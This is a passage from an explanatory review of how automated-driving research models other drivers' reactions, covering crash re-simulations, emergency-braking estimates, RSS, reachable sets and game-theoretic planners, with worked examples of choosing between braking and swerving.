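In one of the head-on cases, a car drifted out of the oncoming lane, and the software avoided a crash by braking to let it pass in front. This could have failed if the other driver had looked up and braked as well, because the car might have stayed in the software's lane, as in the earlier crossing example. Scanlon and colleagues report that the software avoided some of the intersection crashes by small margins, and that differences in how people perceive and react could change the outcomes.

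Waymo's 2020 method modeled other road users' reactions, but only where the replayed paths overlapped. As in replay-based benchmarks, a near miss therefore could not become a crash in the simulation.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), a later Waymo paper, took this possibility into account, though only for a simulated human. It compared the software with a reference model called NIEON (non-impaired with eyes on the conflict), which represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger. The model takes over from the software when a conflict begins, responds after a delay that depends on how quickly the situation becomes surprising, and then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without a swerve.

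NIEON cannot swerve behind a crossing vehicle if that vehicle, braking at 4 m/s² from the moment the swerve begins, would stop in the way. The rule assumes that people are less likely to choose this swerve when they do not know whether the other car will stop. The braking is used only for this check, and the other vehicle did not brake in the simulation itself. The rule never applied in the Chandler crashes.

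### Comparing two drivers

The 2022 paper used the 16 conflicts from the earlier study in which the software needed an urgent manoeuvre. The software avoided 12 of the crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of its six crashes, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

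Assuming that the partner does not react can understate how well both the software and NIEON avoid crashes, yet overstate the difference between them. The software had four crashes left and NIEON had six. If a reacting partner would have prevented half of each, the software would have two left and NIEON three, reducing the gap from two crashes to one. The gap shrinks because the partner sometimes prevents a crash that only the better driver would otherwise have avoided.

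The gap could also grow, or the order could reverse, if the two drivers chose different manoeuvres and the partner's reaction blocked only one. With 16 cases, a few such reactions would be enough for either to happen. Using the same unresponsive partner for both drivers makes the test repeatable, but it does not ensure that the test understates the gap.

### Who gets into the records

The type of record also affects how realistic an unresponsive partner is. In the earlier example based on crash-recorder data, about 87% of all drivers in such conflicts braked, compared with 78% of those who crashed and all of those who avoided a crash. Crash records therefore understate how often drivers brake, while near-crash records overstate it.

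Fatal crashes are an even more selective sample. If one in five crashes without braking is fatal but only one in twenty with braking, only about 47% of the drivers in fatal crashes braked. A researcher who looked only at fatal crashes would conclude that most drivers do nothing, whereas near-crashes alone would suggest that everybody brakes.

The Chandler records probably have this bias. The 2022 paper reports that many of the original drivers were impaired, according to the police, and that many responders seem to have taken too little evasive action or none. It describes this as unsurprising in a sample chosen for its fatal outcomes. Assuming an unresponsive partner is therefore more accurate for these crashes than for most conflicts. But if the software that replaces one driver brakes earlier than the human did, a person who originally had no time to react may now have some.

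Near-crashes are easier to collect than crashes, so researchers sometimes turn them into crashes by removing the driver's response. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022) did this with 131 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 study. The driver behind kept a constant speed when the car ahead braked, as if asleep. The paper describes a sleeping driver as the worst case, apart from a driver who accelerates, which it considers unlikely. That is reasonable for two cars in one lane.

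The artificial crashes still had much lower impact speeds than real ones on German motorways. In 75% of the artificial crashes, the cars' speeds initially differed by no more than 10 km/h, compared with 13% of the real crashes. The real crashes more often involved a car coming up fast behind a slower one, or a car cutting in. Most of the SHRP2 events also happened at lower speeds and away from motorways, so the two sets differ in more than the drivers' reactions. Removing a driver's reaction from a near-crash therefore does not recreate the kind of crash that injures people.

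The same problem could affect driving world models, neural networks that generate video of what happens next on the road. If they learn mostly from footage without crashes, they may leave out crashes that should happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests this on 100 scenes by counting the generated videos that show a collision. People who do not know which model made a video also label how each missing collision was avoided. Another road user may have braked or swerved, the ego vehicle may have left its prescribed path, or the scene may have frozen. In some cases the other road user vanishes.

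### Emergency braking by one car or both

Automatic emergency braking gives a cleaner way to study a reacting partner, because researchers can switch it on in one car or in both. Bareiss, Scanlon and colleagues (2019), in *Crash and injury prevention estimates for intersection driver assistance systems*, reconstructed 501 American crashes in which one car turned left across the path of an oncoming car. They simulated a system that braked automatically and one that only warned the driver, varying the trigger time, computing delay and assumptions about what the sensors could see. The ranges in the table cover all these variations.

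| Cars with the system | Crashes avoided, automatic braking | Crashes avoided, warning only | Fewer front-seat occupants with moderate or worse injuries, automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18–73% | 0–26% | 47–86% |
| Both | 36–84% | 0–32% | 65–93% |

Braking by the second car helped overall, which supports the view that assuming an unresponsive partner gives a cautious count. But the second car in this study braked automatically, with a delay of at most a quarter of a second. The warning system is closer to a human reaction, because the simulated drivers took between 0.69 and 3.2 seconds to respond. Warning the second driver too raised the best result only from 26% to 32%. A human partner who reacts that slowly adds little, so leaving out the reaction makes the average only slightly less accurate.

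The averages also include some crashes that became worse. In these crashes, which Bareiss and colleagues call disbenefit cases, the system failed to prevent the crash and the injuries were more severe than in the original. The researchers did not fully understand why. Their estimates also omit some of the system's possible harm, because they did not count false alarms and assumed that nothing hit either car afterwards.

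If the two cars' chances of avoiding the crash were independent, the best design would avoid 93% of crashes with both cars equipped, or 1 − (1 − 0.73)². In simulation, it avoided 84%. A likely reason is that a late turn leaves both drivers short of time.

As the technology spreads, the first cars to have it bring the largest gains. Let p be the share of cars with the system, s the share of crashes avoided when one car has it and b the share avoided when both do. If equipped cars meet others at random, the total share avoided is

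2p(1 − p)·s + p²·b

With s = 0.73 and b = 0.84, equipping the first tenth of cars avoids about 14% of crashes, while equipping the last tenth adds only about three percentage points. Sander and Lübbe (2018), in *Market penetration of intersection AEB*, found the same pattern in simulations of 792 German crashes between cars on crossing paths. Equipping every car with AEB and a 180-degree sensor avoided about 80% of the crashes.

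Their system braked only when neither driver could still avoid the crash by reasonable braking or steering, so it allowed for a reaction from the other driver. Waiting for a possible reaction can prevent unnecessary braking, but it leaves less time if no reaction comes. Sander found in *Towards Crash-Free Driving*, a thesis on braking at intersections, that the system could avoid substantially more crashes when it could rule out escape paths. In a real car, then, assuming that nobody will react is a reason to brake sooner, and it risks false alarms rather than a biased estimate.

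A system that assumes drivers won't react can brake unnecessarily when they do. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe tested a basic braking system on their 131 original near-crashes, in which every driver had avoided a crash, and found that it would have braked in 28. A version that waited until the driver could no longer steer away comfortably would have braked in about 25, but it also prevented fewer of the artificial crashes. The researchers counted all 28 as false alarms, though they point out that many of these situations were dangerous.

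### Which simulated human to use

When a simulated human replaces the unresponsive partner, the choice of driver model can change the result. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, re-ran 34 rear-end crashes with different models of the following driver. The estimated benefit of a collision warning differed greatly between models built on different principles, while that of automatic braking changed little because the system does not need the driver to respond.

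Tests of braking systems may still need a model of other people. These simulations modeled the driver of the equipped car, and the car ahead could not prevent the crash by reacting. At an intersection, the automatic system replaces only one of the two drivers, so the other driver's reaction can still affect whether they crash.

A reactive model can also err in the other direction. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* warns that car-following models with built-in collision avoidance hide risk. An unresponsive partner's error is easy to recognise, but an overly skilful partner produces reassuring results that look realistic.

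Waymo researchers have continued to work on simulated humans. Johan Engström, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also helped build Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver, described earlier.

Regulators also use simulated human drivers, mainly to set a standard for automated vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. They help determine whether a person could have avoided a crash when the car ahead brakes, when another car cuts in, or when the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. According to Olleja's thesis, the models did not behave like competent and careful drivers in near-crashes from SHRP2. One generally responded later than the real drivers had, and the other much earlier.

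If the reference driver responds too late, a system may pass the regulation despite crashes that people would have avoided, and if it responds too early, a system may fail because of a crash that no person could have prevented. Both models represent the driver of the ego vehicle, so correcting them would not determine how the driver who cut in would react.

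## Planning an evasive manoeuvre when the other may react

Researchers can re-run a crash with a different driver in the other car, but a car on the road has one attempt and must predict beforehand what the other driver will do. Suppose an oncoming car has entered the ego vehicle's lane and left its own lane empty. The ego vehicle can brake in its own lane or swerve into the empty one. The other driver may hold course or steer back into the lane they left. The harm scores in the table are invented and run from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst possible crash).

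| Ego vehicle's manoeuvre | Oncoming car holds course | Oncoming car returns to its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Swerve into the empty lane | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Let q be the chance that the oncoming car returns. The expected loss is 0.30 − 0.28q for braking and 0.02 + 0.58q for swerving. These are equal at q = 0.28/0.86, or about 0.33, and braking is better above that. The threshold is below one half because the wrong choice adds more loss when the car returns (0.58) than when it keeps coming (0.28).

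At the threshold, either manoeuvre has an expected harm of about 0.21, but a planner that could predict the other driver's response perfectly could always limit the harm to 0.02. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from uncertainty about that response. Planners differ mainly in their assumptions about it.

### Assuming that the other car carries on

A planner that assumes no reaction sets q, the probability that the other driver reacts, to zero and swerves. This assumption is easiest to defend when the other driver has too little time left to react. It also means the planner has to check only one prediction of the other vehicle's motion. But if the other driver looks up in time and steers back, the loss from swerving is 0.60 instead of the expected 0.02.

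In ordinary driving, the same assumption makes a car too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a rule that a car may change lanes only if everyone else could continue undisturbed. They reject it because a car that followed it would block traffic. Human drivers merge expecting the car behind to slow down a little.

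### Preparing for everything that is possible

A planner can instead calculate the other car's reachable set, which contains every position and speed the car could have after a given time within fixed limits on steering and braking. A path that avoids this set is safe whatever the other driver does within those limits, so the planner does not need to estimate q.

In an emergency there may be no path that avoids the other car whatever it does. If the oncoming car is 0.9 seconds away and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it could end up 1.6 metres to either side of its present line. To be sure of missing it, the ego vehicle would have to move 3.5 metres sideways instead of 1.9. Even with all its grip used for steering, that takes about 0.85 seconds, and real cars take longer. A cautious planner might then brake, because braking has the lowest worst-case cost (0.30 against 0.60), even if the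 other driver were obviously asleep.

Dense traffic causes the same problem even without an emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a motorway with others on every side. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, whatever it does, and a car that avoided all such situations would have to stay parked.

One remedy is used by the planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which always has a fail-safe manoeuvre that it has already checked and carries out a new plan only if another would be available afterwards. The longer the fail-safe manoeuvre takes, the further ahead the planner has to predict and the larger the reachable sets grow. A planner whose fallback is a gentle stop therefore drives more cautiously than one whose fallback is a hard stop.

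Another remedy is to assume that other road users will not behave illegally. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, guarantees no collisions as long as other road users obey the assumed traffic rules. A car that has drifted into the wrong lane has already broken those rules, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Computing the sets also takes time. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) took 0.457 seconds to compute where a small model vehicle could be 1.65 seconds later, allowing for errors in the model of its motion. Two cars closing at 30 m/s would get almost 14 metres nearer to each other during that computation.

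Their faster method computes only how far the vehicle can get in one direction, such as towards the ego vehicle. It picks the version of the vehicle model that reaches furthest that way and computes the set for that version alone, which takes 0.154 seconds. Checking a left and a right swerve would take about 0.31 seconds. In their tests, the result fell short of the full set by up to 4.8%, so the method gives up some of the certainty that makes reachable sets attractive.

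### Expecting reasonable behaviour

People do not plan for everything that is physically possible. They expect a car ahead to brake hard at times but not to reverse at them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turns such expectations into formulas. For one car following another, the safe distance is

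d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula supposes that the front car brakes at b_max, its hardest reasonable rate, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min. A distance below d is dangerous, and the rear car must respond by braking at b_min or harder.

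In the model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, two cars facing each other in one lane must both brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. They prove that there are no collisions if every car responds properly. Unlike the non-reactive assumption, the model relies on other cars reacting. It also excludes the extreme behaviour that a reachable set includes, so traffic can keep moving.

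The result depends on the chosen values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for a free software version of RSS, suggests starting values for debate. The safety model in UN Regulation No. 157, as set out in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), uses different ones.

| Source | Response time | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's values for RSS | 1 s for the ego vehicle, 2 s for others | Between 4 and 8 m/s²; at least 3 m/s² for a car in its correct lane facing a wrong-way car |
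| UN Regulation No. 157 | 0.75 s for the ego vehicle | Up to 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle, up to 7 m/s² for the other car |
| German rule for automated vehicles | No value | Up to 10 m/s² for the car ahead |
| IEEE 2846 | A limit without a number | Limits without numbers |

With Intel's values, which also include an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² during the response time, a car following another at 50 km/h needs a gap of about 41 metres, whereas German drivers learn to leave 25. In dense traffic other cars would keep filling the larger gap, and Intel acknowledges that a wide spread between the lowest and highest braking rates makes it impossible to take part in traffic. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, add that an emergency system based on RSS may intervene too often. Less cautious values would shorten the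 gap but leave the car exposed when someone brakes harder than assumed. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), fixed values are either unsafe or over-cautious because brakes and road friction vary.

The IEEE 2846 standard lists the assumptions a safety model must make about other road users but does not set their values. The IEEE (2022) overview defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. For an oncoming vehicle, the assumptions include its maximum acceleration and the minimum rate at which it will brake.

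Choosing those limits is hard because the pedestrian speeds collected for the standard range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A companion guide from 2024 covers how to choose the values and update the assumptions as a situation develops, according to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*.

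The oncoming scenario in IEEE 2846 applies only while the collision is avoidable without an emergency manoeuvre, so it does not cover the decision in the table of costs. RSS does cover it, but first assumes that both cars will brake once they are dangerously close. With Intel's values, two cars on a collision course at 15 m/s each reach that point when they are 171 metres apart, 5.7 seconds before impact. If the other driver does not brake, the ego vehicle must look for an evasive manoeuvre, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define as one that avoids a collision if the other car keeps doing what it is doing now. In the emergency itself, RSS therefore goes back to assuming that the other driver does not react.

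It also limits how hard the ego vehicle may swerve. Intel suggests a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s² so that cars in neighbouring lanes can pass without triggering the system. At that rate the ego vehicle would move 8 centimetres sideways in 0.9 seconds, so braking would be the only manoeuvre left. Intel's software does not yet perform evasive manoeuvres, according to *ad-rss-lib Realization*.

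### Sharing the avoidance

If both parties move aside, each has to move only half as far. A car that shifts 0.95 metres instead of 1.9 needs about 30% less time. Roboticists build this shared avoidance into reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method for steering groups of robots and simulated crowds.

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead a robot into a collision if the other one kept its present velocity. Suppose that two robots meet head-on and each picks a new velocity completely outside the set. On the next step there is no conflict left, so both turn back towards their goals, and the conflict returns. They can weave from side to side all the way to the meeting point. Reciprocal velocity obstacles stop the weaving by having each robot go only halfway:

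v_new = ½·(v_now + v_clear)

where v_clear is a velocity that would avoid the collision alone. If both robots follow the rule and pass on matching sides, the two halves add up to a full avoidance and neither has to correct again.

Human drivers have not agreed to such a rule. If the ego vehicle moves its half, 0.95 metres, and the oncoming driver never looks up, the cars hit with an overlap of 0.95 metres. If the driver does look up and steers back to the correct lane, both cars move towards the same side of the road and their movements cancel out. The method suits robots running the same program far better than encounters with unknown human drivers.

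### Planning for both cars at once

A planner can also choose a movement for every car together. Naumann and Stiller (2017), in *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, do this without any radio link between the cars. Their planner works in five steps:

1. It fixes the path of each car and generates many random speed profiles along it.
2. It combines them into sets with one profile per car, and throws out the sets in which cars collide.
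3. It adds up the costs of all the cars in each set, including discomfort, harsh acceleration and passing too close. Costs to the car with right of way count extra.
4. It takes the cheapest set and looks for a "plan B". At every time step, it asks what the other car could do to cause a collision and whether the ego vehicle could still stop or get clear.
5. It drives its own part of the cheapest set that has a plan B. If none has one, it brakes hard.

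Naumann and Stiller tested the planner in two simulated scenes, a left turn at a T-junction and a road that narrows to one lane, and reported only what it chose. At the junction, the car with right of way kept its speed. When the narrowing road had no signs, the car closer to the narrowing went first. When only one of the cars could still prevent a crash, that car gave way even if it had priority. Naumann and Stiller did not simulate a person who ignored the plan.

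Faced with the oncoming car, such a planner would find two low-cost combinations. If the costs in the table are the same for both drivers, braking while the other returns and swerving while the other holds course each cost 0.02, and the danger is that the drivers choose different ones. The extra weight for right of way would favour the first, because the other car is in the wrong lane. But with less than a second left there may be no plan B, and the planner would brake whatever the other driver was doing. It also could not swerve, because its paths are fixed.

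In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) use game theory instead of one total cost. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. Braking and returning is one equilibrium, and swerving and holding course is another. Their method, iterated best response, approaches an equilibrium by adjusting one driver's plan to everyone else's, then the next driver's, and so on.

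Their planner, BIBeR, first generates 128 candidate paths for the ego vehicle over the next four seconds, in its own lane and the neighbouring ones. A neural network predicts five possible paths for each nearby road user and gives each a probability. BIBeR then scores every path of every car for progress, comfort and conflicts with the other cars' paths. It multiplies the weight of each path by

e^(c·R)

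where R is the path's score and c is a confidence between 0 and 1. A path that scores −1 keeps 37% of its weight if c is 1 and 90% if c is 0.1. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle follows its highest-rated path.

The confidence c limits the effect of wrong guesses. BIBeR checks whether each road user's recent movement was closer to the game's prediction or to the neural network's forecast from before the game began. If the network's forecast was closer, c falls and the planner relies more on that forecast.

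Distelzweig and colleagues compared BIBeR with SPDM, a planner that generates the same candidates but assumes other cars keep a constant velocity. The table gives both planners' scores out of 100 in traffic controlled by SMART, the learned model described earlier.

| Scenes | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,118 ordinary scenes | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Random scenes | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Difficult scenes | 75.0 | 75.7 |
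| 30 lane changes | 63.4 | 70.0 |

Allowing for reactions helped most when the ego vehicle had to squeeze into another lane. It made little difference in the difficult scenes and lowered the score by one to three points in the ordinary and random ones. In random scenes with Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic, one round of adjustment raised the progress score from 47 to 87 but reduced safety, lowering the collision score from 99.3 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision (TTC) score from 97.5 to 94.6. After ten rounds, the collision score had recovered to 98.9 but the TTC score only to 95.0.

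In an emergency, this approach is weakest against an inattentive or sleeping driver, because a sleeping driver has no preferences for a game to predict. BIBeR's confidence would fall only after the car had failed to respond as forecast. The policies trained among cars that always yield had a similar weakness. BIBeR also only reweights the network's five predicted paths, so it cannot plan for a return to the proper lane if none of them includes one. Ten rounds raised the computing time from 172 to 257 milliseconds, more than a quarter of the 0.9 seconds in the example.

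### Estimating the chance that the other driver reacts

The planner in the example needs to know only whether q is above or below 0.33. Past crashes offer a starting value, but the 78% braking rate in the American recorder data comes from drivers who were about to hit the car ahead. A driver who has drifted out of lane is more likely to be asleep, drunk or looking at a phone, and the experiments described earlier did not measure how often such drivers recover.

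The oncoming car's movement gives better evidence. If its driver steers back with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car has moved 2 centimetres sideways after a tenth of a second, which is less than the average position error of 4.7 centimetres that Das and Ornik cite for precise vehicle tracking. But its sideways speed is already 0.4 m/s, four times the speed error they cite. A good tracker could therefore detect the return from the car's speed one or two tenths of a second after it begins, sooner than from its position alone.

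The absence of a return is evidence too. Suppose that q starts at 0.5 and that 40% of the drivers who are going to return would have begun within 0.2 seconds. If nothing has happened by then, q falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

If 70% of road users who react would have begun within 0.4 seconds, and the other road user still shows no sign of reacting by then, the probability q that they will react is about 0.23, and the better choice changes from braking to swerving.

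By that time the swerve may no longer be possible. Moving two metres sideways takes at least 0.64 seconds, so a planner that starts 0.9 seconds before impact can watch the other car for only about a quarter of a second. If it starts two seconds before impact, it can watch for 0.4 seconds and still swerve gently, at about 1.6 m/s². Waiting also leaves the other car less room to change course. Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver swerved around a sharply drifting car only after a second round of planning, when the cars were closer.

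Cao and colleagues estimate each driver's style from how the car has been moving, and feed it into a search over possible futures in which other cars react. Their system takes over from the normal driving program only if it estimates that another action would be safer by a set margin. In simulated motorway traffic, it cut collisions without intervening more often than systems with fixed triggers. However, it plans in steps of 0.75 seconds and is designed for cars travelling in the same direction, so it would have time for only one decision about an oncoming car.

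A planner may only be able to estimate a range for q. If that range is 0.2 to 0.6, the expected loss is at most 0.24 for braking and 0.37 for swerving. A planner designed to limit the damage from a bad estimate would brake, although swerving is better at the bottom of the range.

### Helping the other driver react well

The ego vehicle can also try to change q. Suppose q is 0.3 and sounding the horn would raise it to 0.6. Without the horn, swerving is slightly better, at 0.19 against 0.22 for braking. With the horn, braking improves to 0.13 and swerving worsens to 0.37, so braking with the horn is the best of the four options. A planner should therefore choose the warning and the manoeuvre together. The horn urges the other driver to return to their lane, which helps if the ego vehicle stays in its own lane but is dangerous if it swerves into theirs.

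Warnings work only if they come early. Drivers in Lechner and Malaterre's study took about 0.8 seconds to start steering after a hazard appeared. If drivers respond to a horn as quickly, one sounded 0.9 seconds before impact leaves a tenth of a second for steering, enough to move the car 2 centimetres. A horn sounded two seconds before impact leaves 1.2 seconds, enough to move the car almost three metres. As soon as the oncoming car starts to drift, a system could flash its lights and sound the horn, long before the system has to choose a manoeuvre. A false alarm at that stage does far less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop.

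The ego vehicle's movement can also influence other drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues describe a driver who edges towards the next lane so that the car behind makes room. In an emergency, an early and steady swerve into the empty lane might persuade the oncoming driver to stay where they are, so q, the probability that they return, would depend on the manoeuvre. If 60% of drivers would return when the ego vehicle brakes but only 10% when it swerves early, the expected loss is about 0.08 for swerving and 0.13 for braking. Swerving is then better, even though 60% is well above the threshold of 0.33.

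That calculation assumes that the other driver sees the swerve and understands it. Braking in lane depends less on this, because a driver who suddenly looks up is likely to steer back to the correct side of the road by habit. If there is room on its own side, the ego vehicle can also ease towards the kerb while braking, which leaves the other driver's lane free for them to return to.
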